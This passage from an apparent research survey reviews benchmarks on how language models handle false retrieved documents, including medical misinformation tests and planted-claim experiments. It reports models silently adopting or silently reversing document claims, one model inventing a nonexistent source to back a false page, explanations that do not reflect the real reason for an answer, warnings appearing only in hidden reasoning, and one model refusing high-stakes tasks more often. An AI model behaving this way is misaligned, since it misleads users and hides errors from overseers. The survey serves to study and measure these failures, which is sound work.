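| Ordinary prompt | −53.9 | 84.6 | −71.7 | −40.2 | 75.3 | −55.0 |

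The system beat the ordinary prompt with both models, as predicted. But it only tied with Astute RAG on Qwen and lost to GenRead by almost 20 points on Llama. With Llama, GenRead abstained on 62% of questions, which helps when nine in ten passages are false. The selector was also badly overconfident on prose. With Llama, it gave its chosen answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right.

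The scores also don't show that the system helped little when it did answer. On altered passages, the share of Qwen's answers that were wrong fell from 89% with the ordinary prompt to 73% with the system. Llama's share rose slightly, from 84% to 88%, so its whole gain came from answering fewer questions. If 90% of the passages had been original, Llama would have scored 62.3 with the ordinary prompt and 36.5 with the system.

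The clearest case for following the document is Pham Van and Tran's test on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law. Answering from memory, Qwen got 60.5% of them wrong and 33.1% right. The ordinary prompt scored 11.4 and their system 2.0, rising to 8.8 when they set $\pi$ to 0.99. The system also did 16.1 points worse with correct contexts on GRACE questions about who owns or runs an organisation, because Qwen's memory could be out of date. They recommend a $\pi$ of at least 0.9 for statutes, prices, news and internal policies.

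### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

Wu and colleagues tried a simpler way to choose between sources, using only the token probabilities of the model's answers. Their token probability correction works as follows:

1. Ask the question without the passage, and record the answer and the mean probability of its tokens.
2. Ask again with the passage, and record the same two things.
3. Return whichever answer has the higher mean probability, or the answer with the passage if they are equal.

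Comparing the two answers' probabilities gives separate evidence about each source, which a divergence does not. But the probabilities aren't directly comparable, because answers given with a passage mostly have very high probabilities, while the probabilities of prior answers are spread almost evenly. The calibrated version converts each probability into a percentile among answers of the same kind and compares the percentiles. Suppose a prior answer has a probability of 0.85, higher than 80% of prior answers, and the answer with the passage has a probability of 0.95, higher than only 40% of answers with passages. The plain correction picks the passage's answer because its probability is higher, but the calibrated version picks the prior answer because its percentile is higher.

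| Model | Correction | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | Calibrated | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 | None | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 | Plain | 55.6% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 | Calibrated | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

Calibration cut the rate at which GPT-4o adopted false answers on known items from about 61% to 21%, but raised the rate at which it kept its own wrong answer over a correct passage from about 4% to 17%. For Llama 3, the second rate reached almost 38%. These are rates within each kind of conflict, which are double the published biases for the reason given earlier.

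The trade is worthwhile in ClashEval's results because they weight both kinds of conflict equally. By the arithmetic used above, the calibrated correction would stop helping GPT-4o once documents were right in between 72% and 83% of conflicts. The range reflects uncertainty about the answers that match neither source. For Llama 3, the limit is at most about 73%. Comparing percentiles also means that, if the two percentiles are unrelated, the rule will choose the prior answer half the time, however good the documents are.

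The plain correction did less well in Pham Van and Tran's ClashEval test. It scored −47.7 with Qwen, about six points better than the ordinary prompt, but −55.9 with Llama-3.1-8B, about sixteen points worse.

### Situated faithfulness

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen et al., 2024) defines situated faithfulness as the ability to answer correctly whether the context is right or wrong. The model gets each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with a false one, and its score is the average of the two accuracies. Unlike ClashEval's accuracy, this average includes cases in which the passage and the model's own answer are both wrong. A model that knows 60% of the answers can therefore score at most 80%, the average of 100% with correct passages and 60% with false ones.

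RedditQA is a new set of questions paired with false passages that people wrote on Reddit. Human annotators checked that each post led to a wrong answer. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the questions correctly from memory, 94.9% with a correct passage and 12.5% with the Reddit post. Ordinary human mistakes can thus mislead a model as badly as text that another model wrote to mislead it.

The published accuracies also show when GPT-4o was better off reading passages than ignoring them. The last column is calculated from the other three.

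| Questions | From memory | With correct passage | With false passage | Share of passages that must be right for reading to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 90.7% | 96.0% | 23.3% | 93% |
| RedditQA | 84.1% | 94.9% | 12.5% | 87% |
| PopQA (filtered) | 81.0% | 97.3% | 12.3% | 81% |
| Natural Questions | 66.7% | 88.7% | 12.7% | 71% |
| FreshQA (includes changing facts) | 63.3% | 93.7% | 5.7% | 65% |
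| ClashEval | 39.0% | 84.7% | 24.7% | 24% |

Reading from a collection with only one false passage in ten would have made GPT-4o's answers worse on trivia it already knew. On ClashEval's more obscure questions, reading the passages would have improved answers even if three in four were false.

Huang and colleagues compared two ways to outperform either policy. In rule-based methods, a program extracts a confidence score and applies a fixed rule, such as keeping the model's own answer if its confidence is above 0.5. In self-guided methods, the model itself chooses the answer, taking into account that the passage may be wrong and sometimes reasoning about both answers first. The scores below are averages over the six datasets.

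| Model | Memory only | Ordinary prompt with passage | Confidence threshold | Best self-guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 53.9 | 74.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 55.7 |

The stronger models did best when they made the decision themselves, while Llama did better with a rule. In one example, Llama correctly recalled that Richard Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but then accepted a passage that placed his 21 years as mayor in Philadelphia because it had no information about him serving in another city. Training on pairs of good and bad reasoning raised Llama's average score to 62.4.

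Better-calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee better choices. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no rule can use it to decide which answers to keep. They also warn that comparing percentiles can fail when a model's knowledge is very accurate, because the model's prior answer in a low percentile may still be more reliable than a passage's answer in a high one.

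Whether the calibrated correction helps depends on how often the document is right. When Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on ClashEval's own questions, it scored 49.4 with the ordinary prompt, 47.1 with the plain correction and 39.4 with the calibrated one. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite, with accuracy rising from 50.0% to 64.9%. A difference in how often the document was right can explain the reversal. In Huang and colleagues' test, Llama could answer only 19.3% of the questions on its own and half of the passages were correct, so the document was right in about 81% of conflicts. The correction stops helping Llama above roughly 73%.

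## Whether the model reveals the conflict

When a retrieved passage conflicts with a model's own knowledge, the model can report the disagreement instead of just choosing an answer. Pham Van and Tran's system does this by stating the answer from each source before choosing one. Most models don't do this reliably, and a final answer alone doesn't show whether the model detected a conflict.

Suppose a young man arrives at an emergency department with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The right next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from the sac around the heart. A false document recommends thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. If someone asks a model to update the department's trauma protocol from this document, it could respond in at least four ways:

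| Response | What the model writes | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent adoption | A protocol recommending thoracentesis | Nothing about the conflict |
| Flagged adoption | The same protocol, with a note that other guidance disagrees | There is something to check |
| Correction | A protocol recommending pericardiocentesis, with an explanation of the document's error | The error and the right treatment |
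| Refusal | No protocol, usually with a reason | It depends on the reason |

An adoption rate doesn't distinguish silent from flagged adoption, although only a flag gives a doctor a reason to stop and check. RGB did measure how often models reported errors, and ChatGPT reported at most 8% of them, even though the prompt asked it to. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026), the source of the chest-wound example, tested whether newer models reveal a conflict without being asked.

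### Documents that contradict professional knowledge

Luo and colleagues took 150 questions on psychology, economics and health from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of advanced multiple-choice questions. A language model judged 142 of them suitable and picked the most believable wrong answer to each. They then kept the 86 questions that all five tested models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. The results therefore don't cover questions that only some of the models answered this reliably.

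One model wrote a text supporting the wrong answer, without being told whether the answer was right. Another model rewrote the text at three levels of formality. The casual version is a three-sentence LinkedIn post by an invented professional, the medium version is an encyclopaedia-style article with at least five citations, and the formal version is an analytical paper with at least eight references. For comparison, the researchers made a matching set of documents supporting the correct answer.

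Each document came with a low-stakes or high-stakes task. For the chest wound, the low-stakes task was to expand someone's personal study notes, and the high-stakes task was to update an emergency department's protocol. The models had no system prompt, so they had no general rule about which source to trust. The 86 questions, two versions of the evidence, three registers, two levels of stakes and five models give 5,160 combinations.

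The registers differ in length as well as tone. The casual post about the chest wound has 120 words and the medium article has 581, so a more formal document also gives a model more claims to check.

### Silent and flagged adoption

The researchers first ran a simpler multiple-choice test using only the medium articles. They added passages from FaithEval and Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA, and again kept only questions that all five models could already answer correctly. Each model received a false passage, wrote two to four sentences justifying its choice, and then picked an answer.

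Models adopted the false answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval. FaithEval's own scoring would have counted rejecting the false answer as a failure. Models adopted the false answer more often with the new MMLU-Pro documents than with the two older datasets, particularly in psychology. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek.

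Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the models' justifications mentioned it. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Mentions were rarest for the psychology documents, which misled the models most. When models adopted the false answer, they usually did not mention the conflict, but some, particularly Gemini and Qwen, sometimes pointed it out and chose the false answer anyway.

The link between flagging a conflict and keeping the stored answer, mentioned earlier, doesn't show that making a model flag conflicts would make it more accurate. The model may flag the conflict because it has already rejected the document and is justifying that choice.

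*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar failure when models had to weigh several sources. The prompts contained a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source backed its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. Claude Opus 4.5 always identified this fault when it reviewed the claim alone. When the claim was part of the thread, it questioned the statistic in its reasoning in 15.4% of cases, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of those.

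In one example, the suspect source put customer retention at 49% and the others put it at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called that source's interval suspicious, then estimated 52–55%. This shows that a model can notice a fault in a source without discounting it much. It doesn't show a model adopting misleading evidence over a fact it knew, because the models had no stored answer to this question.

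Pradhan and Goley gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical faults to look for. Sonnet 4.5 then relied much less on the source with impossible statistics, but it also relied much less on the same source when its statistics were valid.

### Correcting the document or refusing the task

On the realistic tasks, GPT-5.4 usually did what the user asked, and it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others, but when it complied, it was less likely to flag the conflict. A completed task from Sonnet 5 therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the document is sound.

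Part of this contrast may come from how responses are labeled. A response counts as a correction only if the model produced the requested output, so a refusal that explains the right treatment in detail scores zero for correction. The researchers read 74 refusals themselves and found that only 9 were complete refusals with no output. About 60% of the 74 were due to concerns about clinical accuracy, and some included a corrected draft. A refusal that includes a corrected draft can be very close to GPT-5.4's approach of complying and correcting.

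Luo and colleagues expected a cautious model to comply less and flag more when the stakes were higher. Only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 complied less, and no model matched the expected pattern in every comparison. Flagging hardly changed with the stakes. Sonnet 5 also complied less as the documents became more formal, while the other models' compliance changed little. With more formal documents, it was harder to tell which claims in a response came from the document and which from the model.

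Flags are also less useful if models raise them about correct documents. With the correct documents, models complied much more and flagged much less, but they still flagged some conflicts. Some of these flags may be justified, because the model that wrote the documents could have added errors.

Even when a model is right to flag a conflict, the reader may miss the warning or remain unconvinced. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 crowdworkers rated false statements before and after reading a model's response. After indirect objections, such as calling a claim an oversimplification, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate in only 28.7% of cases and German speakers in 28.6%, compared with 46.7% and 43.8% after explicit refutations. Responses to requests of this kind averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained objections.

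The errors in that study came from the user's own prompt, and the crowdworkers were looking for study resources, not checking facts. People reading a hospital protocol might be more careful. Still, most users don't read a response to see whether it flags a conflict, as a judge does. A refusal is harder to overlook because the user doesn't get a finished document to paste elsewhere.

### Silent corrections

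A model can also hide a conflict by replacing a document's claim with its own answer. If a user asks for a summary of the false chest-wound document and the model writes that the document recommends pericardiocentesis, the summary is wrong even though that is the right treatment. A hospital using such summaries to review its documents would not learn that this one contains a dangerous error.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents, one document at a time. The documents in each pair differed only in whether their main claim agreed with what models generally believe. On sensitive topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, the open model Tulu-3 70B silently reversed the claim it disagreed with in 46.9% of summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.3% but refused to summarise in 46.6%.

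Tulu's training explains much of its behaviour. Before a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, the model reversed the claim in only 6.2% of summaries. Afterwards it did so more often, but with very little extra hedging that might have alerted a reader to the conflict. The later version would look like an improvement if it were judged only by how rarely it repeats falsehoods.

### Plausible errors draw fewer flags

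To measure plausibility, Luo and colleagues had the five tested models rate each medium-register false document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (in agreement with established knowledge). They averaged the five ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number, and compared these scores with the models' responses to the high-stakes tasks.

As the errors became more plausible, the flagging rate fell from nearly 100% to about 25%, with declines in all five models. Compliance rose from roughly 80% to almost 100%, but nearly all of the increase came from Sonnet 5, because the other models complied at every level of plausibility. The models mostly flagged errors that a reader might have caught anyway, and usually did not flag the more convincing ones.

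The ratings have a circularity problem because the same models produced both the ratings and the flags that the ratings predict. If a document makes a model accept a false answer it would otherwise reject, the model may both rate the document as plausible and fail to flag it, so the curve would partly measure the same failure twice. The top score means that a document is already true, yet every document in this comparison supported an answer that all five models had usually rejected when asked directly.

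The models also gave their ratings after reading a full argument for the false claim. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models sway both human and model judgements of plausibility. A high rating may therefore reflect a persuasive argument rather than a believable claim. Ratings from doctors, economists and psychologists who saw only the claim would help distinguish between these explanations.

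The overall direction is still probably right, since it fits the plausibility tests by Sun and colleagues. Some models in the November study rated a document as fully plausible but flagged a conflict when asked to use it, so the ratings and the flags don't measure exactly the same thing.

### Conflicts that appear only in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, often in a trace that chat interfaces hide by default. Luo and colleagues scored these traces separately from the final answers. The table shows whether the traces or the answers contained more flags in the multiple-choice test, and which showed more willingness to do the task in the realistic test.

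| Model | More flags of the conflict | More compliance with the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Most flags of any model overall | Reasoning, by a small margin |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Final answer, by a wide margin | Reasoning |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Reasoning | Final answer |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Reasoning | No consistent difference |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reasoning | No consistent difference |

The reasoning of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek often identified a conflict that the answer left out, so showing users the reasoning would reveal some of the missing warnings. Sonnet's answers disclosed many conflicts that a monitor would miss if it read only the reasoning. According to Pradhan and Goley, OpenAI's interface does not expose GPT-5.4's raw reasoning. The trace was therefore probably a summary, and the comparison between that model's reasoning and its answers deserves less weight.

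### Whether stated reasoning explains a changed answer

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation changes when its decision does. It used 200 PopQA questions, half about the most viewed subjects on Wikipedia and half about the least viewed. The eight model set-ups included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without internal reasoning. The models reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

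Jeripity Venkata's study had four conditions. In two of them, one for popular subjects and one for obscure ones, the model answered first and then saw the false claim. A third condition told the model to use only the document, and a fourth told it to rely on its own knowledge. For the obscure subjects, Jeripity Venkata found 71 pairs of responses in which the same model followed the document after giving its own answer but resisted it when told to use its own knowledge, or the reverse.

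He removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the explanations, then measured how similar the rest was. A score of 1 would mean that two texts were effectively identical:

| Explanations compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, same decision | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite decisions | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

Explanations for opposite decisions were 96% as similar to each other as explanations for the same decision. In one pair, a false claim described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, as a politician. Claude accepted the claim in one response and rejected it in the other, but both responses mentioned his astronomy, the comet Ikeya-Seki and his guitar teaching. Claude rated its confidence at 4 both times.

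This is good evidence that reciting facts about a subject doesn't reveal why a model chose one source, but weaker evidence that the explanations contain no reason at all. Two texts about Seki will share most of their content whatever they conclude, and a model would most naturally say which source it trusted in the phrases that were removed. In the response that accepted the claim, Claude also suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, which is a reason for accepting the document but hardly affects the similarity score.

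Only GPT-4o's explanations changed reliably with its decisions, and that result is based on 12 pairs. For the models with internal reasoning, the hidden text differed more between opposite decisions (similarity of 0.709) than the visible explanation did (0.787). Gemini accounted for most of this difference, and Claude showed none in its seven pairs.

On obscure subjects, models gave slightly higher confidence ratings when they had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. Models with lower ratings were also more likely to follow the document. These analyses leave out answers that matched neither source, which made up 22–51% of some models' responses on obscure subjects.

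Sometimes a model invented support for the document. After reading that The Hague was in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. An automatic detector flagged 15.2% of Llama's document-following answers as claiming independent knowledge like this. About 40% of the detector's flags were wrong, so the true rate is probably nearer 9%. Such an answer is worse than silently repeating the document's error, because the error appears to have a second source.

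Models very rarely concluded that a document was wrong and then followed it anyway. Jeripity Venkata confirmed one case in 2,263 responses. In flagged adoption, models therefore seem to notice a problem and explain it away, as Claude did with the second Tsutomu Seki, more often than they knowingly give a wrong answer.

### How far to trust the model judges

Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response in the November study flagged the conflict. The paper does not report how often this judge agreed with human readers. Flagging is harder to judge than whether a response contains a planted name, because one judge might count "some sources differ" as a flag while another treats it as ordinary hedging.

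Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three automatic methods to judge whether 10,276 reasoning traces acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. The rates were 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The methods differed in whether mentioning the hint was enough or the hint had to serve as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by one method and seventh by another. With another judge, the figure of one third for flagged conflicts could shift by a similar amount, and the ranking of the five models could also change.

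Opus 4.8 might also favour Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges can favour their own outputs even when giving yes-or-no verdicts on objective criteria. On coding tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.78 times as often as those of unrelated models, but it showed no such bias on the other two benchmarks. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference in Sonnet 5 when it graded with a detailed rubric. Any bias towards Sonnet here is probably small, and it could not explain why GPT-5.4 did better on corrections.

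A judge's own knowledge can interfere with its grading too. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-5's result is evidence against Sun and colleagues' suspicion that stronger models may make this problem worse.

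In the November study, a convincing false document is more likely to affect how the judge scores corrections than how it scores flags. The judge can detect that a response mentions a disagreement without determining which side is right. To credit a correction, it has to assess whether the replacement claim rests on good evidence, and the false document could mislead it as well as the model being tested.

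## Medical documents, multiple sources and search agents

Most of the adoption rates so far come from prompts with one short passage that a researcher or a model had altered. In practice, a retrieval system may give the model a long web page, several documents that contradict one another, or a search tool and no documents. Each of these settings changes what the model has to do, and the rates from altered passages apply to some of them better than to others.

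### Synthetic and real conflicts

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, objected that earlier tests used false documents to overturn correct answers, whereas people mostly use retrieval to fix wrong ones. They first asked each model questions without a passage and kept only those it answered wrongly. They then dropped questions whose original, truthful passage didn't clearly contradict the model's answer, and showed the model the passage for each remaining question. They used six standard question sets and five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

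Llama 2-7B kept its wrong answer on only 0.4–3.4% of questions, depending on the set, and Mixtral-8x7B on 0.1–6.2%. The models in ClashEval also rarely kept wrong answers. Both Llama and Mixtral gave the right answer about 77% of the time, so they replaced one wrong answer with another on roughly a fifth of the questions.

This is the opposite case in the first section's table, so the study can't show how often models adopt a real document that is false. It does suggest that models also readily follow documents that weren't written for a test.

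The few failures were more likely when the passage also contained the model's wrong answer. For example, one question asks who the main performer was at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The model's prior answer was Beyoncé, the right answer is Coldplay, and the passage mentions both. Among the questions on which Llama 2-7B kept its wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage in 32–88% of cases, compared with 5–28% across all the conflicts. Kortukov and colleagues then added the model's wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, one of the six datasets, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2-7B kept from 0.4% to 12.0%.

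The same effect could matter for planted errors. Test designers try to keep the true answer out of a false passage, but a real page that spreads a falsehood often mentions the truth in order to dispute it, and seeing the true answer might help a model keep it. If so, tests whose passages omit the true answer overstate how often models adopt the falsehood from such pages. This is a guess, since the experiment covered only cases where the model's prior answer was wrong.

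*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRUID, the collection of real evidence that Augenstein compared with synthetic datasets. It pairs 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources with 5,490 snippets of evidence, most of them from an automatic search of Google and Bing. Paid annotators judged whether each snippet supported or refuted its claim. About half of the snippets had no clear stance or too little information to settle the claim, whereas a synthetic passage always supports or refutes it.

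Conflicts were less common in DRUID than in synthetic data, though calling them "rare" seems too strong. Llama 3.1-8B's own judgement conflicted with 58.1% of the DRUID snippets that supported a claim, compared with 97.4% of supporting passages in CounterFact and 71.2% of refuting passages in the dataset by Xie and colleagues. The share across all of DRUID must be lower than 58.1%, because so many of its snippets neither support nor refute a claim.

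To measure how much a snippet affects a model, Hagström and colleagues compared the probabilities of three answers (true, false and none) before and after the model read it. They rescaled each change by the largest change possible:

$$\Delta P = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}} & \text{if the probability rose} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it fell} \end{cases}$$

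The score averages the three changes, with the sign reversed for the two answers that the snippet opposes. Suppose a snippet refutes a claim and moves "false" from 0.5 to 0.75, "true" from 0.4 to 0.2 and "none" from 0.1 to 0.05. Each change is half the maximum possible, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

With the synthetic datasets, models moved strongly towards supporting evidence and often away from refuting evidence. With DRUID, they reacted less to supporting evidence and seldom moved away from refuting evidence. The synthetic passages seem to exaggerate reactions in both directions. No single feature of a snippet predicted its effect well, although snippets from fact-checking sites had more influence than most. The study tested only two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B, and its score rises when a model moves towards the evidence,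 whether or not the evidence is true. The results give a reason to expect different adoption rates with real pages, but the study does not estimate the size of the difference.

### Real health pages

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested models on false pages that people had put on the web. Each of its 920 items combines a yes-or-no health question, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss, with one page that gives the right answer and one that gives the wrong answer. The questions and pages come from the health misinformation tracks of TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations in which assessors judged each page by hand. Each model answered with no page, with each page alone, and with both pages in both orders.

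| Model | No page | Correct page | False page | Both, correct first | Both, false first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

When a question has only two possible answers, a model that gives up the correct one after reading a false page must have adopted the page's answer. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1-8B with extra medical training, gave up 31.9% of its correct answers, and the original Llama gave up 58.7%. The paper's separate counts of switched answers imply lower rates of 28.5% and 51.7%. The accuracies in the table show only that the rate was between 17% and 46% for GPT-4o and between 47% and 72% for GPT-4.1 mini.

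The check on what the models know is weak, however. The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a model could seem to know most of them by always answering "no". The 920 items also cover only 81 distinct questions. The models were also prompted to answer from the page, so a model that relied on a false page was following instructions, as in *FaithEval*.

The pages average 2,347 words, which also complicates the results. Llama was less accurate with a correct page than with no page, so some of its loss of accuracy on false pages probably comes from difficulty with long documents. GPT-4o did not have this difficulty. By the calculation used earlier for reliable and unreliable collections, reading one page would improve GPT-4o's answers if more than about 39% of pages were correct. For GPT-4.1 mini, the threshold would be about 71%.

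### Planted medical claims

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) returns to invented claims, but with newer models and a stricter check. It has 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five medical datasets, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote a sentence supporting each wrong option. A model answers each question first without any added text, then again with one of the false sentences, and a failure counts only if the first answer was right. In one example, a made-up official threshold leads a model to switch from the right melanoma treatment to the wrong one.

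Across 11 model set-ups, adding a single sentence made the models change 51.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones. They changed 45.4% of their correct answers to the option the sentence supported, which is the adoption rate on known items, and 6.1% to another wrong option. GPT-5.4 lost 36.1% of its correct answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 39.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 65.0%, although Gemini had been the most accurate without the added sentence.

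More reasoning reduced some models' losses to false claims and increased others'. GPT-5.4's losses fell from 39.6% with no reasoning to 36.1% with medium reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's losses rose from 37.5% to 54.0% with more reasoning, even though it became more accurate on the original questions.

The losses varied more with the type of claim. Invented exceptions to a rule overturned 64.1% of correct answers and invented thresholds 60.9%, but striking irrelevant details overturned only 20.9%. Claims with no stated source overturned 65.2% of correct answers. Attributing claims to a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure raised this only to 69.5%, while attributing them to the patient lowered it to 18.5%.

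A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked a sample of the items. In 84.3% of reviews, they judged that the original answer was still correct after the added sentence. In the rest, roughly one in six, changing the answer may have been reasonable. The panel also reviewed 89 responses for harm and judged that 34 (38.2%) were wrong, had adopted the false claim and could do serious harm. That percentage comes from a sample made up mostly of failures, since at least 75 of the 89 responses were wrong, a much higher share than in the benchmark overall.

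Omar and colleagues published a much larger test in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, they ran 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, with false claims in real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios approved by clinicians. Safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language. Zhou and colleagues describe the study as measuring whether models accepted a false claim and recognised the faulty reasoning around it. *MedMisBench* and, less strictly, *HealthContradict* instead measure how often a model gives up an answer it had already got right.

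*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), a follow-up on part of *MedMisBench*, suggests that users would often get no warning about misleading text. It tested three reasoning models with fabricated evidence and with bare assertions. The models mentioned the misleading text in 81–98% of their reasoning traces but in only 7–90% of their responses, and they mentioned bare assertions less often than fabricated evidence. A monitor model detected 78% of the corrupted decisions, with a 5% false-alarm rate, when it had guidance and could read an open model's trace, but at most 32% from responses alone.

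### Several documents at once

Most retrieval systems return several documents, so the effect of a false one depends on the others. Wu and colleagues tested this in ClashEval by giving models five documents instead of one. GPT-4o gave the answer from a wrong context instead of its own correct answer in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2% with one document. But with five documents, Claude Opus also gave the answer from a correct context less often, in 77.8% of cases instead of 90.1%.

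Any one passage seems to have less influence when it shares the prompt with four others. This explains both figures more simply than better judgement, which would fit only the first. A longer prompt can make a model less likely to adopt a false document, but also less likely to use a true one. A single-passage rate therefore probably overstates adoption for a system that retrieves many documents of which only one is false.

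When two documents contradict each other, their order affects models' accuracy. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six open models on the *HealthContradict* items with the two pages in both orders. Every model was more accurate with the correct page first. Average accuracy was 82.5% in that order and 71.4% in the other, and reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. The models averaged 82.4% with no pages, so providing both pages raised average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points even in the better order.

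The order effect differs greatly between models. Phi-4 scored 84.7% with the correct page first and 65.3% with the false page first, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 83.6% and 81.5%. In the earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, some models did not benefit from having the correct page first. A small medical model did almost six points better when the correct page came second, and Meditron3-8B did about equally well in both orders. An evaluation that always puts the planted document in the same position could therefore favour some models for reasons that have little to do with how they weigh evidence.

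Han and colleagues also tested whether a system could avoid errors by answering only when the model was confident. With a false page alone, this made accuracy slightly worse, because the models were often confident in the page's answer. When the system answered only about a quarter of the questions, a detector trained to identify confident mistakes raised accuracy by 33.4 points over using confidence alone. But they trained that detector on prompts that also contained only a false page. A detector trained across conditions ranked errors no better than chance, and in deployment the condition would not be known in advance.

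Repetition can also make a claim more persuasive without adding evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) paired 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with 15,058 documents from Google searches. Each model answered before it saw any documents, then received documents that all opposed its answer. These were either different pages or paraphrases of one page.

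| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Answers changed by paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did in every model. The answers that changed took an average of 1.7–2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3–1.5 different documents. The limited number of documents may explain part of the gap in the table. A typical question has only four or five pages on each side, whereas one page can yield any number of paraphrases, so the repeated claim may have had more chances to change the answer.

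The questions have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its answer hasn't necessarily made an error. The experiment is still relevant to misinformation, because copying a false article across several sites is easier than producing independent evidence for it. Naphade also found that models tended to favour the documents that came first. He asked Llama 3.1-70B which document had most influenced its answer. For only 26% of questions, it named the document whose removal changed its answer the most.

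True evidence in the same prompt protects models, at least when it is as direct as the false claim. In a second version of the *MedMisBench* test, the prompt included one supporting sentence for every answer option, including the correct one. Models lost 18.7% of their correct answers, compared with 51.5% when they saw a single false sentence. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning lost 4.2%, while the worst of the open and medical models lost 52.0%.

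### One false page in an agent's search results

A search agent writes its own queries, chooses what to read and decides when it has enough information, so it could look for a second source when a page seems doubtful. Three benchmarks from 2026 show that agents often don't look for one, or don't use what they find.

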